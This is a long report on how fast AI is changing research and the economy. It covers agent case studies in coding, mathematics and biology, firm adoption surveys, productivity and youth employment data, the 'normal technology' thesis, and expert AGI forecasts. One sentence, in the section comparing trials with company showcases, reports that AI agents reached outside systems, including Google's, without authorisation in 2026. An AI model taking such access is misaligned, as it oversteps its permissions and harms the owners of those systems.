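Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many of METR's programmers used, had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Researchers struggle to run and publish trials fast enough to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of the biology trial. The trial was published almost eight months after it began, long enough for time horizons to more than quadruple if they double every 3.6 months.

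Findings about people will probably stay true for longer than findings about AI models. Programmers may still misjudge how much time AI saves them, and novices may still fail to spot bad advice, long after models have stopped making the mistakes they made in 2025.

No laboratory trial of this kind seems to have appeared with 2026 models. The closest substitute is a non-randomised comparison. Anthropic had two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. On one target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier Adaptyv Bio contest, according to Anthropic figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic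 Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*.

The contest probably exaggerates the gap, because weak entries lower the human average. Anthropic says a success rate of 10 to 15% is typical in the field, which would still make the model about three times as successful. Testing the designs in the laboratory took weeks, regardless of how quickly the AI produced them.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

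Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. In 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust. The article *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to do this by hand. With Sumner supervising, Claude did it in 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

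The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner split the work among four groups of 16 Claude agents, which rewrote the code in about two days. Every change went through two AI reviews. Even so, the finished code would not compile into a working program, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Sumner also had to intervene, for example by banning commands that slowed the agents down.

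Sumner has a conflict of interest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 before its release. But the programmer Simon Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it ran on the new version of Bun (Willison, 2026). He also quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Willison's inspection confirms that the new code works in a widely used product, but not that people will find it easy to maintain.

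A year's work for a small team is several thousand hours, hundreds of times the longest time horizon that METR can measure reliably. No single agent worked for nearly that long. The job broke into many small pieces, the old code showed what each new piece had to do, and automated checks could find many of the errors. When all three conditions hold, agents with horizons of hours can already finish a year-long project, but the conditions rarely hold for designing a new product.

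### A Millennium problem and 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether this can happen.

People at OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related one. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier set of equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens and had a proof after 88 hours.

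Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This makes a hidden error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by AI so far, if it survives further scrutiny. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid in the proof, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, and OpenAI says this matches two of the statements in the Clay Institute's wording of the problem. The institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it.

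How much the agents relied on other people is in dispute. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. They put the cost of OpenAI's computing at about $15 million. Even on the most generous reading, the rumour helped, because OpenAI learned from it where a large effort might succeed, and judging that is part of a mathematician's job.

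In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result that OpenAI chose to publish for about 9% of the problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians, who did not endorse the results.

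Reporting the number of attempts was an improvement. When OpenAI announced in August ten problems solved for under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many attempts at that price had failed.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. By mid-October OpenAI had revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because mathematicians could have read only a small part of the collection by then. If one expert needed a week for each manuscript, checking all of them would take about 14 years.

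Many of the proofs have Lean versions, which reduces that burden but doesn't make the proofs readable. In an essay summarised by 24tv.ua, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once if he had been reviewing it for a journal. Other people have to understand a proof before they can build on its ideas, so mathematics may advance more slowly than the number of solved problems suggests.

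### An enzyme system with more than one claimant

Anthropic's biology result is the most direct test of Amodei's hope that AI will find the next CRISPR. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude worked with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and selected 20 for a closer look. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed that two genes in viruses that infect bacteria sat beside a series of short DNA repeats, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

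People chose the area to search, gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work. Biologists already knew the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein that belong with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

A scientist at the University of Copenhagen doubts that Claude made its finding alone. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched that work. Outsiders can't tell whether the research influenced the finding without records that only Anthropic holds. Claude found in a day something that specialists were already studying, but if it drew on their research, the case is evidence of fast searching and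 not of discovery.

Other scientists had not reviewed the result when Anthropic published it, and nobody yet knows what the system does. With CRISPR, the long delay came between noticing the repeats and finding a use for them. AI may shorten that delay too, but this case covers only the start of it.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What people did | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Its creator | Designed the process and intervened when it went wrong | AI reviewers, a compiler, and users of the finished software |
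| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour | Directed the agents | Lean; the Clay Institute had not accepted it at the announcement |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, which posed about 4,000 problems | Selected the results to publish | Lean for many, mathematicians for some |
| Protein binders | Anthropic | Wrote the instructions; made and tested the proteins | Two outside firms |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's scientists | Gave instructions and ran the experiments | Anthropic's own laboratory |

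### Typical use and best use

METR's original trial and the Bun port took place about a year apart, and both involved experienced programmers working on code they knew well. The programmers in the trial were 19% slower with AI, while Sumner did a year's work about 33 times as fast. Better models explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from how people choose which results to report.

Researchers running a trial choose the question before they know the answer and count every task, including those on which AI is useless. Their participants have ordinary skill with AI and ordinary reasons to use it. Companies looking for an impressive case give their best model to their most skilled users, spend whatever it takes on a suitable problem, and announce the successes. All five cases in the table come from a company that made the model or from its employees. For OpenAI's manuscripts, researchers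 running a trial would have reported that the model failed nine times in ten, while a company could announce hundreds of solved problems.

Whether trials or single cases matter more depends on the kind of transformation. In research, one success can make up for many failures if someone can recognise it, so the best cases are a reasonable guide to what AI might do for mathematics or the early stages of drug discovery. Economic growth depends much more on how AI performs across millions of ordinary jobs, so trials are the better guide there.

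Neither the trials nor the single cases transfer easily to a world with far more capable agents. In the programming and biology trials, a person still had to ask for help, judge the answer and act on it, which limits the gain however good the AI becomes. Such trials could badly underestimate powerful AI, which would take over the whole task. The persuasion study is more informative here because the AI did the job itself. The single cases also come closer to that world, but in each one people supplied a clear goal, and most had a quick way to test at least part of the result. They show what agents can do under good conditions, but not how much of the world's work offers them. Autonomy also has consequences well before superintelligence. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents reached outside systems without authorisation several times in 2026, including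 Google's.

A better trial would give some multi-week projects to AI agents alone and others to human teams, then have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. Nobody seems to have run one. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or experiments in which each programmer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. But METR found that people who rely on AI are increasingly unwilling to join a group that has to work without it.

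## Adoption, jobs and output in the economy so far

Demand for AI is evident from programmers who refuse to work without it and from AI companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second quarter and over three times as much as in all of 2025. By the end of October its sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

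Auditors have checked only some of these figures. American rules require an audit only of the full-year accounts in a prospectus, so the most reliable figure is Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The quarterly figures are the company's own. The $81 billion is a run rate, which is a year's revenue if sales continue at their recent pace.

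When sales are growing quickly, a run rate can be far above the revenue of the year just ended. OpenAI finished 2025 with a run rate of over $20 billion, but its audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion, according to a leaked statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Run rates are also easy to get wrong. This autumn investors heard that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 70%, applied that to an August figure of $40 billion, and estimated a run rate of about $70 billion. The actual run rate in September was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

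Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is partly due to different accounting. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as revenue, and lists the partners' cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its 20% share of sales through Microsoft's cloud.

The two companies' combined run rate is about $130 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass 10% of world output in a little over four years. Customers would pay that much only if AI were doing a large share of the world's work. So either revenue growth will slow sharply before about 2031, or the economy will have started to change a great deal by then.

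In August OpenAI said its products reached more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, 2026). But someone counted as a weekly user may ask only one question, and the revenue comes from a narrower group. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

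### How many firms use AI

The best regular measure of business use is an American survey that asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. An analysis by the office-rental company WeWork, which appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, shows a rise from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July.

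Earlier figures aren't comparable with these. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which could leave out much office work. It now asks about "any business function". TechInformed reports that the broader wording almost doubled the measured share, so the jump in AI use that charts show at the end of 2025 is mostly due to the new wording.

Sceptics had just taken the old series as a sign of weak demand. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, estimated from the survey, had slipped to 11%. The new series has risen since, though not dramatically.

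Most American firms are tiny, which keeps down the overall share that use AI. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, against less than 20% of those with four or fewer. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a supplement to the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60%. They also found that use was shallow, with 57% of the firms that used AI doing so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

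Other surveys have found far higher rates of adoption. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of their results, reports that 69% of firms used some form of AI, including 78% of those in the United States. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of small firms whose owners had attended its training programme used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

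| Who answered | Question | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, July 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 21.7% |
| American firms weighted by staff, winter 2025–26 | Use in at least one business function | 32% |
| Executives of American firms, winter 2025–26 | Any AI technology | 78% |
| Alumni of the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |

The Census figure is the best guide to the whole economy, because owners who sign up for a business course, as the Goldman Sachs alumni did, are not typical. The last row is still useful evidence of how deeply businesses use AI. Only 15% of the alumni had fully integrated it into their core operations.

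Firms have also become good at predicting their own adoption. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were using it. If use follows the usual S-shaped curve through the January and July figures, half of American firms will use AI by about the start of 2029 and nine in ten by about 2033. These dates are uncertain because the curve is fitted to only two points. They also refer to any use of AI, which comes well before a firm reorganises its work.

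### From more code to more software

AI is most advanced in programming, and companies spend the most on it there, so any effect on output should be visible there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within twelve months, measured by pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the main program.

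Early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. He and colleagues compared each programmer with the same person's earlier record and subtracted whatever changed for everyone:

**effect of AI = change in a programmer's output after starting to use AI − change in the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same**

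A programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. It reached 1.5 times the old level under the strictest controls, and twice the old level after about nine months of use. The company as a whole nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Programmers also didn't raise their output by splitting work into smaller pull requests, since the added ones were larger than before.

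These are some of the largest gains anyone has measured in ordinary work, and a big change from METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. But nobody assigned the tools at random, so the study can't rule out that people started using AI just when they had a lot of code to write. The company also paid for unlimited use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest.

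As programmers produced more code, the amount each reviewer had to check doubled, and there is no sign that the company's reviewers spent twice as long checking it. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed flat, so quality did not visibly suffer, but some kinds of damage, such as code that nobody understands, take longer to appear.

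*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In that code, 17% of pull requests now carry traces of AI. People review about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, but less than 30% of those from "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, down from about 50% in early 2024.

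Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of new software rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding increase in downloads. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The loss at each step has a different cause. Before code is released, someone has to check the changes, combine them with other people's, test the result and decide whether it is ready. People will then download the product only if they want it, and someone who already has a good calendar app doesn't need two more, even if they cost little to write.

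If software releases grew with the fourth root of coding activity, a 2.8-fold rise in activity would produce about 1.29 times as many releases, which is close to the increase observed. Even an eightfold rise in code, like the one Anthropic has reported, would then produce only about 1.7 times as many finished products. One study can't establish such a rule, and the relationship would change if agents also did the checking and testing. Faster checking would not increase demand, however, so it would not make up for the missing downloads.

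### Profits and national productivity

Large companies are moving from trying AI out to using it widely. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

Profits are a poor measure of how useful a technology is, though. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs, competition pushes prices down and the clients get most of the benefit. Productivity, or output per hour of work, would rise even if profits didn't.

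Few executives had noticed a rise in productivity by the start of 2026. In the four-country survey, 89% said that AI had not affected it over the previous three years, and the average gain was about 0.3%. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, according to Klement on Investing's *High hopes* (2026). That is around half a percentage point a year, several times Acemoglu's estimate but far too small to meet any definition of transformation. Their forecasts deserve little weight, because they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week themselves and answered before most of the agents of 2026 came out.

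Official statistics are more encouraging but harder to interpret. American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

AI can't explain all of this improvement, since the faster period began almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth also hasn't picked up as AI has improved. It was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, according to figures Trading Economics (2026) published in March, and the latest annual rate is no higher. We can learn almost nothing from a single quarter, because revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already revised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change as large as the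 difference between the two long periods.

A rough calculation suggests that the productivity statistics leave room for a modest effect from AI but very little for a large one. One estimate is that American workers used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5% of their hours in August 2024. If it saved a quarter of that time, productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. If use had since grown to 10% of all hours with the same saving, productivity would be about 2.5% higher than without AI. Spread over two years, that would account for more than half of all recent growth, which seems too much.

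Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share has been falling for over two decades, so AI is at most the latest of several causes, though economists would expect such a fall if machines were replacing people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Beginners are the obvious place to look for job losses from AI, because they do much of the routine work that AI does well. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported the best-known evidence, using records from a large payroll company. In their August 2026 update, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers.

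The 19% figure is a gap between groups of workers, not the share of young people in these jobs who have been sacked. Such a gap can open because firms stop hiring or because the comparison group grows. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

The main difficulty is that jobs exposed to AI have other things in common. Most are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Even without AI, employers may have become less willing to hire beginners for such jobs because training someone over video calls is hard. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern after leaving out jobs suited to remote work, but this weakens the check because it also removes many of the most exposed jobs.

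Wu found no spike in unemployment among graduates as a whole. This finding and the Stanford result could both be right. Suppose a fifth of young graduates work in highly exposed jobs, employment in those jobs is 19% lower, and a quarter of the people affected are unemployed while the rest have found other work or gone back to study. Graduate unemployment would then rise by less than one percentage point (0.20 × 0.19 × 0.25 ≈ 0.01), which is easy to miss in a weak job market.

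The American job market has been weak for reasons other than AI. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2.0 million in 2024, and economists blame much of this on trade and immigration policy, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). Some firms investing in AI are also unsure how many people they will need, according to the same article, which would reduce hiring even if AI had not yet replaced anyone.

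| Evidence | What it can identify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) | A gap between young workers in exposed jobs and their peers | Whether AI, remote work or something else about those jobs caused it |
| Unemployment among graduates (Wu) | Whether graduates in general are struggling to find work | Losses in a few occupations, and people who took a worse job or stopped looking |
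| Employers' answers to surveys | Whether managers believe that AI has changed their staffing | Jobs that a firm would have created without AI |

More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment over three years. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, 84% reported no change in staff, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some. Overall, the evidence is consistent with a real but narrow loss of openings for beginners, not with the automation of most paid work. AI is a plausible but unproven cause of that loss.

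### "AI as Normal Technology"

For Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, none of this is surprising. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. "Normal" is not meant as an insult, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that both of them reviewed in draft, sets out the stages that they think AI has to go through:

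- **Invention:** researchers find new methods, such as a way to train language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products that do a particular job, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- **Adoption:** people and firms start to use the products.
- **Diffusion:** firms, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

AI companies control how fast they invent things, but not how fast a hospital reorganises to use them. Slow adoption also slows invention, because developers learn what is wrong with a product by watching people use it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person in about three hours because it could play against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken far longer. The work behind them began about 20 years ago, and each improvement had to be shown to work on real roads.

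Narayanan and Kapoor think that most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Developers can't train AI on knowledge that firms keep as trade secrets or never write down. A system can also do well in tests and still fail in use. For example, a tool from the American company Epic for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Organisations are right to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can kill, and society limits experiments on patients and economies.

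They also doubt that people are taking up AI faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But computers were expensive, many chatbots are free, and most people who tried AI used it for very little of their working time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their commentary on the thesis, they find it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought readers round to their view, because their argument is about how institutions change and a much better model would not refute it.

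Electrification is the closest precedent for AI's adoption and economic effects so far. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first public power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

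The delay came mainly from the design of the factories and had little to do with the quality of the motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so its owners packed the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved some fuel. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build light, single-storey factories, but it made sense to wait until the old buildings wore out.

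A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is at about the same stage as a factory with one big electric motor. The company that He and colleagues studied went further in programming, but its review process, designed for people who write code slowly, became an obstacle. If AI takes as long as electricity did, 20 to 40 years, then counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the change would come between 2042 and 2062. Only the earliest part of that range falls before the 2046 limit.

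That calculation counts from the release of ChatGPT rather than the arrival of powerful AI, which helps the case for an early transformation. Firms won't have to learn later what they learn from using today's systems, such as how to organise their data and whom to hold responsible for an agent's mistakes. The lag after powerful AI arrives could therefore be shorter than the whole process of diffusion. But firms that have organised their work around supervising agents may have to reorganise it once agents no longer need supervision.

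Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about the limits of AI itself. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Giving to charity is hardly against anyone's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded, but human persuaders are clearly further from the limits of persuasion than the essay implies.

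They also expect people to keep close control of AI, because poorly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to make business sense. More and more jobs would then consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Evidence from coding in 2026 suggests otherwise. When checking became the bottleneck at one company, people checked less and left the rest to software, and the company saw no rise in mistakes that would have made it stop. Programming may be unusual, since a bad change is easy to undo. Hospitals and banks have stronger reasons to keep people involved.

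### Could agents shorten the lag?

The best reply to the comparison with electricity is that firms might not need to reorganize for AI agents the way they redesigned factories for electric motors. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would use the same software, read the same emails and attend the same meetings as a remote employee, and firms already know how to take on a remote employee within weeks.

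Agents could also do much of the work needed to deploy them. They can connect old databases, rewrite manuals and train staff, which firms now pay consultants to do slowly. Gains in old code were weak at He and colleagues' company, though Claude's translation of Bun shows how agents might overcome this obstacle. But a 20-year-old payroll system often lacks automated checks like Bun's, and the person who understood it has often retired.

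A firm needs almost no new equipment to use an AI agent for office work. It needs an account and a contract, whereas factories switching to electricity had to buy motors and put up buildings. The equipment for agents is in the AI companies' data centres, so a shortage of chips could still limit how many firms can use them. Firms adopting robots would again have to invest in equipment and buildings, as factories did.

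Spending by existing customers is the best evidence from 2026 for a short adoption lag. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which implies that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Firms don't increase their spending ninefold on something they are merely trying out. By comparison, manufacturers took two decades after 1899 to raise electricity's share of factory power from under 5% to half.

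However, the figures for software releases suggest that it's possible to buy a lot of AI without producing much more. Even with unlimited AI and a direct order from senior management, the programmers studied by He and colleagues took most of a year to double one measure of their work. That is very fast compared with electrification, but they were in a single department where AI works unusually well, and they didn't need permission from regulators, unions or customers.

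Competition might speed up adoption where persuasion fails. A new firm with few staff and no old code or habits could build itself around AI agents from the start and take customers from firms that change slowly, much as Uber did to taxi companies. Second Thoughts raises this possibility, and the larger gains in newer code are consistent with it. This would work best in software, media and advertising. A start-up can't easily open a rival hospital or tax authority, so the slowest institutions would also face the least competition.

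The weak effects so far are roughly what both sides should expect. People who predict a short lag say it begins when agents can work without supervision, which they can't yet do reliably. Output could change abruptly once agents no longer need supervisors, so we can't infer from four slow years with assistants whether the first four years with powerful AI would also be slow.

But these years are also the only evidence so far. About four years after ChatGPT's launch, roughly a fifth of American firms use AI, mostly for a few tasks, and productivity is growing at about the same rate as before the latest models. No lag yet measured, for AI or for electricity, supports a forecast that the world will be transformed 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. That forecast depends on the argument that AI able to work without supervision would spread through an economy differently from a tool, which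 can't be fairly tested until firms can use such AI.

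## Surveys, forecasting panels and financial markets

Nobody can yet measure how quickly autonomous AI would spread, so any date for the transformation is a judgement. AI researchers and professional forecasters have expressed many such judgements as numbers, and investors reveal theirs through the prices they pay. But most survey questions are about when AI will be able to do something, and few are about when it will have changed the world.

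### What AI researchers expect

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their estimates of when such AI will arrive exclude any delay before it is adopted.

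AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered before GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and before nearly everything that AI agents have achieved.

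| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Much later |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date barely moved in six years, then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Some of that shift could be due to a change in who answered, because AI Impacts had about 700 participants from two venues in 2022 and 2,778 from six in 2023.

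An older survey suggests that the long decline is less steady than it looks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported forecasts that experts made more than a decade before the latest round. Their median dates for AI that could do most professions as well as a typical person were around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. That was a lower bar than in the latest round, but experts were already giving dates in the 2040s long before language models worked.

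### How wording moves the answer

In the 2024 round, the forecast dates for every task and for every occupation are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think the different definitions and questions are part of the reason.

A likely contributor is what people think about just before they answer. Before people answer the question about occupations, they estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated. This brings the hardest cases to mind, while people asked about "every task" consider it only in the abstract. If this explanation is right, 2042 is probably too early an answer to the question as written. But powerful AI doesn't have to do physical work, so a survey that asked about it might still get a date before 2042.

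Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it happens by a given year. Both forms should produce the same curve of probability over time, but someone might say "2045" when asked for the 50% date and only "30%" when asked about the next 20 years. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the event stays the same.

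Some experts think AGI already exists under a looser definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small and informal to compare with AI Impacts' surveys, but it is a reason to be wary of AGI forecasts that don't define the term.

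### A median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of forecasting politics and economics. The institute reported the panel's answers from April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The panel forecast whether and when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters 2047.

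A median of 2050 leaves room for AGI by 2046, because the typical expert places half of their probability before 2050, and some of it well before. How much falls well before 2050 depends on the shape of the curve, which two simple assumptions can roughly bracket. One spreads the earlier half evenly from 2026 to 2050. The other uses a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of eight years. The table multiplies both results by 80% to allow for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

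| AGI exists by | If the earlier half is evenly spread | If it is bunched around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 17% | 3% |
| 2041 | 25% | 10% |
| 2046 | 33% | 25% |

The middle row applies to a transformation by 2046 after a five-year lag, for which the experts' answers imply a chance of 10 to 25%. This range is rough because combining the medians of two separate questions doesn't give the exact median for both together.

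The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 28% by 2036 and 38% by 2041, even though the definition includes physical tasks.

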